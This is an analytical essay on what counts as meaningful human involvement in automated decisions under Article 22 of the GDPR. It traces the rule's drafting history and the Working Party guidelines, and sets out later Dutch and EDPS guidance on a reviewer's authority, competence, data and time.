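# Meaningful human involvement in GDPR automated decisions and its relation to meaningful human control of weapons

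## Article 22 of the GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. It has applied since May 2018 and covers decisions with serious consequences, such as the refusal of credit, a job or a welfare benefit. It does not cover decisions in which a human takes a real part.

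Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan online. Software scores the application below the bank's threshold and recommends refusal, and a clerk confirms the recommendation within seconds. If the clerk's confirmation counts as a human decision, the bank has to follow only the GDPR's general rules. Otherwise, the refusal is unlawful unless the bank can rely on one of three exceptions, and even then the applicant can demand that a person look at the case again.

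### The four paragraphs of Article 22

The GDPR places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It gives rights to the data subject, the person the data are about. Here the bank is the controller and the applicant is the data subject.

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects for that person or affect them to a similar degree. Profiling counts as automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all be met: a decision, sole reliance on automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. That case also began with a loan, which a lender had refused OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers'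 creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the score itself, because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost every case.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. Credit scoring is an example, but an automated decision doesn't have to involve profiling. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities until May 2018, illustrated this with speeding fines in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A system that issues fines on camera evidence alone makes automated decisions without necessarily profiling anyone. It does profile drivers if it monitors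 their habits over time and bases the size of the fine on them.

A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or denying housing benefit or citizenship. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the GDPR doesn't define it. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human intervention. The Working Party added decisions about access to health services and university places. It thought most targeted advertising would fall below the threshold, though repeated adverts for high-interest loans might reach it if the advertiser knows the person is in financial trouble. A refused loan plainly qualifies, so the only question in the clerk's case is whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

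Article 22(2) lifts the rule when the decision is necessary for a contract between the data subject and the controller, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the data subject has given explicit consent. The Working Party read "necessary" strictly, so a controller cannot rely on the contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. But it accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to do the initial screening. Laws that authorise automated decisions can include measures against fraud and tax evasion.

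Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must offer the data subject at least human intervention, a chance to put their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide "suitable" safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) pointed out in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that the GDPR's drafters left open what would be suitable. The CJEU partly settled this in 2023, when it read recital 71 as requiring such laws to provide at least the same rights.

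Article 22(4) restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Even a decision that fits an exception may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the controller must have suitable safeguards in place.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

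The word "right" in Article 22(1) caused a dispute before the GDPR began to apply. If the paragraph creates only a right to object, a controller may let software decide until someone objects. If it is a prohibition, the controller may not start unless an exception applies. The difference matters most to people who never learn that software made a decision about them, because they will not object.

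The Working Party called Article 22 a prohibition in its draft of October 2017, and some practitioners thought this was wrong. Meyer, in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, reported the objections of two privacy lawyers, Eduardo Ustaran and Elle Todd. Ustaran argued that Article 22 sits in Chapter III, on the rights of the data subject, and that the chapter aims to give people control of their data, not to ban things that controllers do. He added that the legislators wrote explicit bans where they wanted them: under Article 9 the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and Article 6 makes any processing lawful "only if" a listed condition applies. Todd noted that the British regulator had described Article 22 as a right that a person may exercise. Ustaran also expected a prohibition to outlaw personalised pricing by default wherever it affected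 people significantly. Explicit consent would be the only exception, and he thought it unrealistic that shops would obtain it.

The final guidelines of February 2018 kept the prohibition, and the Working Party set out its reasons in an annex. The placement of Article 22 in Chapter III proves little, because that chapter also contains duties that controllers must fulfil without anyone asking, such as the duty to inform people about the use of their data. The section heading names the right to object and automated decision-making separately. Recital 71's statement that such decisions "should be allowed" in certain cases implies that they are otherwise prohibited.

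The Working Party's best argument is that the exceptions for contract and consent would serve no purpose if Article 22(1) were only a right to object, and an objection brought in a human. People covered by those exceptions can already bring in a human under Article 22(3), so the exceptions would change nothing. The Working Party also argued that nobody can consent to processing and object to it at the same time. That is less convincing, since a law could coherently let people give up their right to object in advance. The annex contains no reply to the comparison with Articles 6 and 9.

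Most legal scholars agreed with the Working Party, according to Lazcoz and de Hert, who name Luca Tosoni as an exception. The CJEU then settled the matter for the current text of the GDPR, holding that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that a breach does not depend on any individual invoking the right.

The European Commission later tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The Commission's Digital Omnibus is a package of proposed amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. In a joint opinion on the package, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for the prohibition to stay, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on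 the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, and the existing wording stays in force meanwhile.

### How much the guidelines weigh

The Working Party's guidelines on the GDPR are advisory, and courts are free to read the law differently, but the guidelines still carry weight. Rijo records that the EDPB endorsed them on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The EDPB's members are the national authorities that investigate complaints and impose fines, so a controller that disregards the guidelines can expect to have to defend itself.

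Judges may find the guidelines persuasive. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam read Article 22 as a prohibition before the CJEU did. When the CJEU adopted the same reading, its paragraph on the prohibition cited the opinion of the Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser on the case, rather than the guidelines. The Court did not have to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, because the question before it already described SCHUFA's scoring as automated. The judgment therefore firmly supports the prohibition reading but does not settle the clerk's position.

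### What turns on "solely"

The Working Party described two versions of an online loan. In the first, a person decides whether to lend, helped by a profile that software produced. In the second, an algorithm decides and the system sends out the answer "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". Only the second version needs an exception under Article 22(2) and is subject to the right to demand human intervention, the limit on sensitive data in Article 22(4) and the specific duty to explain the logic involved. When an employee decides, the bank still has to obey the rest of the GDPR. It needs a lawful basis for using the data, and the Working Party thought it would also need a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to the people affected.

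Controllers therefore have a reason to add a human, which is not improper in itself. The Working Party suggested that a controller with no exception to rely on could redesign its process by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention". But a clerk who confirms every score costs much less than one who studies every file, and the two look the same on an organisation chart. For this reason, the Working Party required human involvement to be meaningful and not a token gesture.

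The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 in 2026 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about profiling, as the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system had automatically suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision.

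Even a clerk acting in good faith may succumb to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, lists some of the reasons. A computer's recommendation can look rational or even infallible. Staff may not have the time, context or skill to form their own view, and following the advice lets them feel less responsible for the result.

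Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that many of the risks of discrimination are much the same whether a decision is fully or partly automated, yet Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions. When a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, the article does not apply as long as the employee does more than rubber-stamp it. The applicant is badly placed to find out whether the employee did. Lazcoz and de Hert note that data subjects have no individual right to information about the human whose involvement keeps a decision outside the rule.

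### Before the effect, or on request

A human in the loop takes part in each decision before it has any effect. The clerk is one, at least in form. Lazcoz and de Hert contrast this with a human out of the loop, who steps in only when asked, as Article 22(3) provides. By then a lawful, solely automated decision has already been issued. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose website refuses loans automatically and whose customers can phone to have a person reconsider.

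An appeals line of this kind does not make up for the lack of human involvement in the original decision. The bank's automatic refusals remain solely automated decisions, and Article 22(1) forbids them unless an exception applies, however good the later review is. The timing also matters to the people affected, as Uber's drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were inactive. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

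Review on request also has the weakness that it helps only people who know about the decision and are willing to contest it. But it has one advantage over the clerk's check, because the Working Party expected the later reviewer to consider any additional information the data subject supplies, which a clerk with a score on a screen may never see.

Since 2013, participants in the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons have used a similar phrase, "meaningful human control", to describe the human role in the use of force. The questions are what meaningful human involvement requires of someone in the clerk's position and whether the two standards later merged in AI ethics and law.

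## How data protection law came to ask for meaningful human involvement

The concern that people will simply confirm a computer's output, like a bank clerk who confirms every score, is older than the GDPR. France restricted decisions based on automated profiles in 1978, and in 1992 the European Commission warned that people who use sophisticated software may defer to it and give up their own responsibility. Yet the legislation covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, without specifying how much a human had to contribute. In October 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement had to be "meaningful".

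### France's 1978 law and the 1995 directive

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed a person's behaviour, even partly, on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile in these decisions, but not as the "sole basis" (*seul fondement*). The law also entitled people to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

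Courts could not rely on a profile, even though a human judge takes part in every judgment. Everyone else could use one as long as the decision also rested on something else, and the law did not specify how much. European legislation later adopted only this weaker "sole basis" rule.

When the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990, it said the rule on automated decisions protected a person's interest in "participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him" (quoted in Lazcoz and de Hert). The Commission thought that powerful institutions would take this influence away if they relied only on someone's "data shadow", the picture of a person that their records give.

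The Commission gave another reason in its amended proposal of 1992, COM(92) 422. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, it feared that the results of sophisticated software would look objective and incontrovertible, and that a human decision-maker might attach too much weight to them and abdicate responsibility. The Commission accepted that data processing could assist a decision, but it wanted human judgment to retain a role. One of its examples was an employer who rejects a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test.

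The 1990 and 1992 explanations call for different remedies. The 1990 concern was about people's ability to influence decisions, which requires a person who will listen to them. Article 22(3) of the GDPR later provided for one. The 1992 concern was about decision-makers who defer to software. A human is already involved in that case, so adding another helps only if that person exercises judgment. Lazcoz and de Hert link the 1990 concern to people's ability to contest decisions and the 1992 concern to the accountability of controllers, which they think lawyers usually forget.

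Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, which the EU adopted in 1995, did little about the 1992 concern. It required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or significant effects and was "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. In contract cases, one possible safeguard was an arrangement that let the person put their point of view, but the article did not say that a human would hear it.

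On a literal reading, the employer in the Commission's example could avoid Article 15 by having a manager sign the rejection, even if the manager was the kind of deferential decision-maker the Commission had described.

### Why Article 15 was little used

In *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, Veale and Edwards (2017) called the right to prevent automated decisions "little-used". Lazcoz and de Hert write that authorities rarely enforced Article 15, lawyers understood it poorly and controllers could easily get around it. Some scholars regarded it as a second-class right. It was never central to a case before the CJEU, and national courts rarely ruled on it.

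Article 15 was narrow, which is part of the explanation. Bygrave points out in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that it applied only where someone used a personal profile, a limit that Article 22 of the GDPR dropped. A speeding fine issued on camera evidence alone would probably have fallen outside Article 15. The decision also had to have a serious effect and involve no human.

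Bygrave calls the word "solely" a stumbling block. The few courts that considered Article 15 or Article 22 tended to find that the system was not fully automated. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in January 2014, in a case about SCHUFA's credit scores. Some authors took this judgment to mean that a very small human contribution would satisfy the law. Lazcoz and de Hert disagree and question its relevance, but to support a stricter standard they rely mainly on guidelines that the Working Party issued more than three years later.

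So a controller had an easy way to stay outside Article 15, and until 2017 there was little official guidance that a nominal human would not be enough. The 1992 explanation suggested as much, but it was a comment on a draft, and the final wording of Article 15 did not specify how a court should treat a person who merely passed on a computer's result.

### What changed during the drafting of the GDPR

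The Commission's proposal for the GDPR, published in January 2012, kept the word "solely". It added "the right to obtain human intervention" as an example of a safeguard for automated decisions in contract cases. This right would have let people request a review, but the proposal did not describe what a human had to contribute before a decision took effect.

The Commission had read the Council of Europe's 2010 recommendation on profiling, which Bygrave identifies as an influence on the proposal. In a passage about statistical tools, the memorandum to that recommendation says that "Human common sense and logic play no part in establishing these correlations". The remark is about how software finds patterns, not about the person who later receives the result and must decide whether to follow it.

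In its March 2014 version of the GDPR, the European Parliament required that profiling with legal or similarly significant effects not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. Such profiling also had to "include human assessment", and the person affected was to receive an explanation of the decision reached afterwards.

The practical difference would have been large. Suppose a clerk reads a loan application, phones the applicant's employer to check the salary, and then refuses the loan mainly because of an automated credit score. Because of the clerk's work, the decision is not based solely on automated processing. But it may well be based predominantly on automated processing, in which case Parliament's version would have applied. That version would also have covered a clerk who confirms the score within seconds, and nobody would have had to argue about whether such a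 brief check counts as involvement.

With "predominantly", a regulator would have had to compare how much the score influenced the clerk with how much everything else did, and clerks do not usually record this. The rule might also have covered many ordinary lending decisions, since lenders rely heavily on scores even when they read the file. Still, the wording would have removed most of the advantage of adding a nominal human.

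The GDPR that the EU adopted on 27 April 2016 went back to "solely". Of two directives adopted the same day, the one on data protection in law enforcement also refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the one on airline passenger records forbids harmful decisions taken "only by reason of" such processing. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment". This wording probably comes from Parliament's version, where "such assessment" clearly referred to a human assessment.

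Dropping "predominantly" left open whether a human who contributes nothing can take a decision outside the rule, and how to treat a human whose contribution is real but small. The legislative record is little help with either question. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the preparatory documents concentrate on profiling and its discriminatory effects and do little to explain the purpose of Article 22. According to Bygrave, machine learning and big data were not prominent in the negotiations.

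Lazcoz and de Hert believe that legislators should have specified in the GDPR that human intervention must be meaningful. They would replace "solely" with a reference to automated processing "without meaningful human intervention", and they would give people a right to meaningful intervention when they ask for a review. The text adopted in 2016 did not specify what kind of human involvement counted, so data protection authorities had to do so.

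### The draft guidelines of October 2017

The Article 29 Working Party adopted its draft guidelines on 3 October 2017. It first read "based solely on automated processing" literally, to mean that there is no human involvement in the decision process. It then added that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated.

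The next sentence set the new standard by requiring the controller to make sure that any oversight of the decision was "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Working Party wanted this oversight to come from someone who had the authority and competence to change the decision and who would consider the available data. It reconciled this standard with the word "solely" by treating a decision with only token human involvement as solely automated.

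This was close to the Commission's thinking in 1992, since both texts deal with a person who is present but adds no judgment. However, the draft does not cite the 1992 document, and its passage on human involvement has no footnote.

The wording was also unsettled. Besides meaningful "oversight", the Working Party referred to "meaningful intervention" by humans before a bank grants a mortgage, and gave an example of a loan decided by an algorithm without "meaningful human input". Input is a weak requirement, though the terms could be read as synonyms. An employee who types the applicant's income into the system provides input that may well change the result, without ever looking at the decision.

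### What the consultation responses asked for

The Working Party invited comments on the draft until 28 November 2017. Privacy International, a London-based organisation that campaigns for the right to privacy, responded with *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines* (2017). It supported the statement about fabricated involvement but wanted a fuller explanation of what qualifies as human intervention, especially where the processing is complex and opaque.

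Privacy International's main argument was that a formal human decision can hide a decisive automated one. Its example was COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American criminal courts, which scores how likely someone is to commit a future crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had approved the tool's use in 2016. A judge makes the final decision, but Privacy International argued that the score can determine the outcome, particularly if the judge relies on nothing else or has received no warning about its flaws. It supported this with research on automation bias, citing a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

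Privacy International therefore proposed a demanding standard, under which the reviewer should be able to determine whether the profile is accurate, fair and free of discrimination, and should have enough technical understanding to know how profiling goes wrong. The system would also have to be interpretable, auditable and explainable. The organisation criticised the draft's requirement that reviewers consider "all the available input and output data", saying that this is not always feasible with machine learning and that doing it would not in itself show meaningful involvement.

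Privacy International noticed a consequence of the proposal and asked the Working Party whether a human can ever be meaningfully involved in the decisions of a model that nobody can interpret, or whether Article 22 applies to all of them. If the Working Party had said that Article 22 applies to them all, the legal position would have depended on the choice of model as much as on the reviewer's work, and controllers would have had a strong reason to avoid opaque systems for decisions about credit, jobs and benefits.

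Privacy International agreed with Veale and Edwards that a data protection impact assessment was the natural place to check whether a decision is solely automated. It pointed out that the Working Party's recent guidance on these assessments did not mention Article 22.

*Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2017) asked the Working Party to treat Article 22(1) as a right that individuals may invoke, rather than as a prohibition. The Centre (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton & Williams, is funded by the firm and 56 member companies. It argued that the text did not require a prohibition, and that one would rule out useful and safe automated decisions and hold back machine learning in Europe. It also asked for a high threshold for "similarly significant" effects, so that the article would cover only the decisions with the greatest impact.

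Both requests would have made the quality of the human less important, because fewer decisions would have needed one before they took effect.

CIPL also discussed, in a footnote, an advertiser who buys a list of people in financial difficulty from a data broker and aims adverts at them. It suggested that this deliberate step arguably involves the advertiser in the decision, so the targeting is no longer solely automated. This is a very broad idea of involvement, because the advertiser chooses a category of people and never looks at any of them individually. Privacy International had observed that human decisions shape even purely automated processing. If such choices counted as involvement, hardly any decision would be solely automated, since somebody always selects the data and sets the threshold.

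Other organisations shared CIPL's objection to the prohibition. Jisc, a British provider of digital services to universities and colleges, argued in *Article 29 guidelines on profiling and automated decision making* (2017) that the wording of Article 22 did not support a ban. It expected a ban to make controllers ask for consent too often and to deter beneficial uses of new technology. Jisc urged the Working Party to return to its 2013 position.

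### The final text of February 2018

The Article 29 Working Party adopted the final guidelines on 6 February 2018. It kept its warning about fabricated involvement, the contrast between meaningful oversight and a token gesture, and the requirement that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. It changed several other passages about the human reviewer.

| Passage | Draft, October 2017 | Final text, February 2018 |
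|---|---|---|
| Name for the human's part | "human intervention" | "human involvement" |
| What the reviewer considers | "all the available input and output data" | "all the relevant data" |
| What is missing when an algorithm decides on a loan | "any meaningful human input" | "any prior and meaningful assessment by a human" |
| Record in the impact assessment | No requirement | The degree of human involvement and the stage at which it takes place |

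The GDPR also uses "human intervention" to mean review on request. The Working Party wrote "human involvement" in the key sentence, which made it easier to tell that review from a human's part in the original decision. Elsewhere, the final text still uses "human intervention" for both.

The new wording of the loan example is more exact. "Prior" excludes a review that comes only after the decision. "Assessment" means more than "input", because someone who supplies a figure to the system has not assessed anything. Parliament had used the word "assessment" in 2014.

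Changing "all the available input and output data" to "all the relevant data" made the standard more workable. A credit model may draw on thousands of data points, and an employee can learn nothing about the applicant from most of them. The Working Party's draft had already used "all the relevant data" for the reviewer who acts on request, so the final text used the same wording for both roles. But the controller now has to make the first decision about which data are relevant.

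The duty to record human involvement was the most useful addition. A controller that claims its employees take part in decisions should be able to produce a document from its impact assessment that describes what they do and when. The word "degree" implies that involvement can vary, but under Article 22 a decision is either based solely on automated processing or it is not, and the Working Party did not say what degree of involvement is enough. The clerk who phones the employer and then mostly follows the score is very likely involved enough, though the guidelines do not discuss such a case.

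The new text on data and on impact assessments at least partly addressed two of Privacy International's points. The guidelines do not attribute changes to particular responses, so the group's influence is likely but unproven. The final text did not adopt the group's larger requests. It does not require the reviewer to have technical knowledge of profiling beyond "competence", it does not make meaningful involvement depend on an interpretable system, and it does not answer the question about uninterpretable models.

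CIPL lost the argument about the prohibition but had more success with the threshold for significant effects. It had objected to the phrase "more than trivial", to a cross-reference to guidance on another subject, and to the example of a customer whose phone is cut off over an unpaid bill. The final version's section on significant effects contains none of these. The Working Party thus somewhat narrowed the range of decisions that need meaningful human involvement, but left its requirements for that involvement largely unchanged.

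### The sources behind the guidelines

The Working Party listed the works it had taken into account in an annex, which grew from 25 entries in the draft to 30 in the final version. Ten are its own opinions, guidelines and other papers. Seven come from individual data protection authorities, among them the British, Norwegian and Belgian ones, and four from the Council of Europe. The rest are a mixture:

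- a discussion paper on big data by the EU's financial supervisors
- reports from the US Senate, on data brokers, and the House of Lords, on children and the internet
- three academic papers on explaining automated decisions, one of them by Edwards and Veale
- a UNICEF paper on children's privacy
- a *New York Times* article on the algorithms behind New York City's services
- an Australian government guide to automated assistance in administrative decisions

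The footnotes cite the GDPR and much the same kinds of material. They also cite a few sources on narrower points, including a study that predicted personal traits from Facebook "likes", an EU study of marketing to children and a direct marketing code of conduct. No title in the footnotes or the annex concerns weapons or any other military use of automation. This is relevant to whether the authorities borrowed the word "meaningful" from the weapons debate, although drafters seldom give a source for an ordinary word.

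The list also omits research on how people supervise machines, even though Privacy International had drawn attention to it. The closest item is the Australian guide from 2007. The Working Party added this guide only in the final version, with an access date of 9 January 2018, three months after the sentence about meaningful oversight became public.

The GDPR itself contained a closer model for the word "meaningful". Articles 13, 14 and 15 require controllers to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The 1995 directive had granted access to the logic but did not use the word "meaningful". When the Working Party wrote its guidelines on Article 22 in 2017, it therefore had to explain what "meaningful" meant for information, which it did a few pages after its sentence about human involvement.

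"Meaningful" has a different sense when it describes information than when it describes human oversight. Information is meaningful if the person who receives it can understand it, and Bygrave reads the requirement as one of explanation suited to that person's needs. Oversight that is easy to understand can still be a token gesture, because it is meaningful only if the human can change the result and actually considers doing so. Between the draft and the final version, the Working Party refined its account of meaningful information to say that the data subject must be able to understand the reasons for the decision. It explained meaningful oversight only by contrasting it with a token gesture and by setting short requirements on the reviewer's authority, competence and data.

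## What a reviewer must have and do for involvement to count

On pages 20 and 21 of its final guidelines, the Working Party asked for a reviewer who actually influences the result, has the authority and competence to change it, and considers all the relevant data. It also asked the controller to record, in its impact assessment, the reviewer's role in the decision. The Working Party wrote that the controller "must" ensure that oversight is meaningful but used "should" for the rest, so falling short on one point does not necessarily make a decision solely automated.

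Two regulators have since gone into more detail. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, released a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for consultation in March 2025. It published the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) in its TechDispatch series in September. In May 2026 it added a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*.

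None of these texts binds a court. The EDPS said that the TechDispatch does not offer a legal interpretation, and it did not design the checklist as a formal compliance test. The Dutch guidance matters more in practice, because the authority that wrote it also enforces the GDPR. In August 2025 the authority applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration, which has more than 100 tools for selecting cases that need extra attention. It gave its reasoning in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which explains its request for a plan of action.

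### Actual influence on the result

In the Working Party's example of a decision that is not solely automated, software produces in effect a recommendation, and a person "reviews and takes account of other factors" before deciding. A decision is solely automated if an employee routinely applies profiles and never affects the outcome.

It is harder to say whether involvement counts when a loan officer reads every file carefully but always agrees with the software. The bank's statistics don't distinguish this officer from one who accepts every recommendation without reading the file. But if influence required disagreement, a careful reviewer would stop counting once the software became accurate enough. It makes more sense to ask whether the officer is really open to disagreeing, and what would happen if they did.

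The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes roughly this approach. It told the tax administration that human involvement is meaningful if a human's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. The reviewer must be able to go against the algorithm and must do so when necessary. "Determines" is stronger than the Working Party's "influence" and could exclude a reviewer who only makes small adjustments to a result.

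The reviewer's place in the process also affects how much influence they can have. In its March draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared software that labels a pupil a "slacker" with software that supplies several pieces of information and leaves a teacher or other assessor to draw a conclusion. In the first case the decision has essentially been made before the human sees it, though the authority accepted that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. According to the authority's summary of the consultation responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), some respondents thought an algorithm should never give the reviewer a finished decision.

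The seniority of the person who signs a decision does not affect whether it is solely automated. Suppose a senior official at a benefits office signs a list of 400 automated refusals without assessing any of the claims. Even if the official knows benefits law very well, all 400 decisions are solely automated unless someone else assessed the claims. If caseworkers examined each claim beforehand and were free to change the result, the decisions were made by humans and the signature only confirms them.

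If the official reads 40 of the 400 files before signing, only those 40 claimants get a human decision, because Article 22 protects each person individually. The EDPS accepted that reviewing a sample is sometimes the only practical way to monitor a high-volume system. However, it warned that such reviews usually come after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. The 10 per cent sample it suggested in the checklist was for auditing decision logs, not for deciding cases.

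### Authority to change the decision

A reviewer has authority if they can change the result without someone else's permission. Organisations can grant this authority formally and still leave the reviewer unable to use it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has explained to them how to correct the error.

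Superiors can also informally take back a reviewer's authority to override. The EDPS described how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they had too much work and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

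According to the EDPS checklist, the task description should explicitly mention the power to override, and operators should be able to halt the whole system without risking reprisals.

It is less clear whether involvement counts when a clerk may override the software but must justify each override to a manager. Because agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation and perhaps an awkward conversation, the clerk could easily be pushed towards agreement over a few hundred files. Yet a duty to give reasons cannot by itself disqualify the review. The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse all overrides, and a respondent to the Dutch consultation proposed letting reviewers register their disagreement so that an outside supervisor could trace how a decision was made.

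If the manager can reject the clerk's justification, the manager has the authority over the decision, and the bank would have to show that the manager is competent and has considered the file. If the manager only reads the reasons afterwards, the clerk keeps the authority. The bank could then remove most of the pressure to follow the software by requiring a sentence of reasons for every decision, including those that agree with it.

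Reviewers also hold back if they expect to be blamed for mistakes. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that organisations might hold individual reviewers responsible for errors that result from broader choices. The reviewer's presence would then give the system legitimacy while making it harder to hold anyone accountable. The EDPS likewise wants the whole process to be investigated when failures occur.

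### Competence

The Working Party did not explain what competence means. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens divided it into the knowledge and skill to make the decision and a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Its questions for organisations include whether the reviewer could decide without the algorithm and whether the reviewer has a basic knowledge of statistics.

Few people have both kinds of competence, and assessing an algorithm's output can be harder than making the decision without its help. For specialised fields such as medicine, the authority suggested a "team-in-the-loop", in which those who decide about people work with colleagues who understand the algorithm.

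Professional standing doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can interpret a system's output. The EDPS gave the example of a Basque tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. It was built for the police, and judges later used it too. Both groups reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed its recommendations uncritically. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers cases in which the system failed, and its checklist includes periodic tests in which reviewers decide without the system. These tests seem particularly useful because people who no longer decide for themselves may lose the ability to notice a bad recommendation.

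### All the relevant data

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the relevant data can go beyond what the algorithm processed. For example, an algorithm may treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a human can see that somebody misplaced a comma. An address field may be empty because the person's address is protected, or a warehouse worker may have clocked in late after a dentist's appointment. If reviewers cannot consider such facts, the authority thinks the decision may still count as solely automated.

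More data is not always better, because extra questions can burden the person concerned and the GDPR's data minimisation principle limits what a reviewer may collect. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer does not strictly need. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what is relevant. The Dutch authority would let reviewers add factors to the controller's list.

A decision can fail the data requirement however competent the reviewer is. It would fail if a credit analyst with twenty years' experience saw only an applicant's score of 0.5 and two buttons, "approve" and "refuse", without the application itself. The Dutch authority used the same number as an example of abstract data, because nobody can tell from 0.5 alone what the score is based on or how it compares with others.

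A link to the full file would help only if the analyst opened it, because the Working Party expected the reviewer to consider the data. The order of information also matters. People tend to stick with their first impression, so an analyst who sees the word "risk" before reading the file may mainly find reasons to agree.

### Time to review

The Working Party did not mention time in this passage, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the tax administration that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder a reviewer so much that the decision may count as solely automated. This is perhaps the authority's most practical addition, because a controller that halves its review staff could make lawful decisions unlawful without changing any software.

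How much time a reviewer needs depends on the task, and the Dutch authority declined to name an ideal amount. The EDPS pointed out that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether that person is breaking the law. Similarly, two minutes may be enough to compare a payslip with the income on a loan application, but they are not enough to decide whether a family's irregular income is a sign of fraud.

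It also matters whether the two minutes are an average or a limit. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on most files and half an hour on a difficult one can exercise judgment where it is needed. If the system moves to the next file after two minutes, or a daily target makes longer reviews impossible, the reviewer cannot finish reviewing the difficult ones.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had such targets. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and employees were responsible for checking the automated debt notices. The EDPS noted that many employees processed the notices without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy. In its checklist, the EDPS proposes a maximum workload for each shift.

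### People the reviewer never sees

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that the tax administration could use software to select risky returns without a specific law authorising it. One of its conditions was meaningful human review before the selection has significant consequences for the taxpayer. An inspector then sees only the returns the software flags. If the inspector properly examines a flagged return before correcting the tax, the correction is not solely automated.

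Being flagged can itself affect people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thought that a light, routine check does not normally affect someone significantly, but that the effect can be significant when the administration keeps a record of the risk label or shares it for other purposes, or when the same people face extra scrutiny year after year. Its example was people with a chronic illness or disability who have low incomes and deduct high care costs. The inspector's review comes too late to prevent these effects, however good it is.

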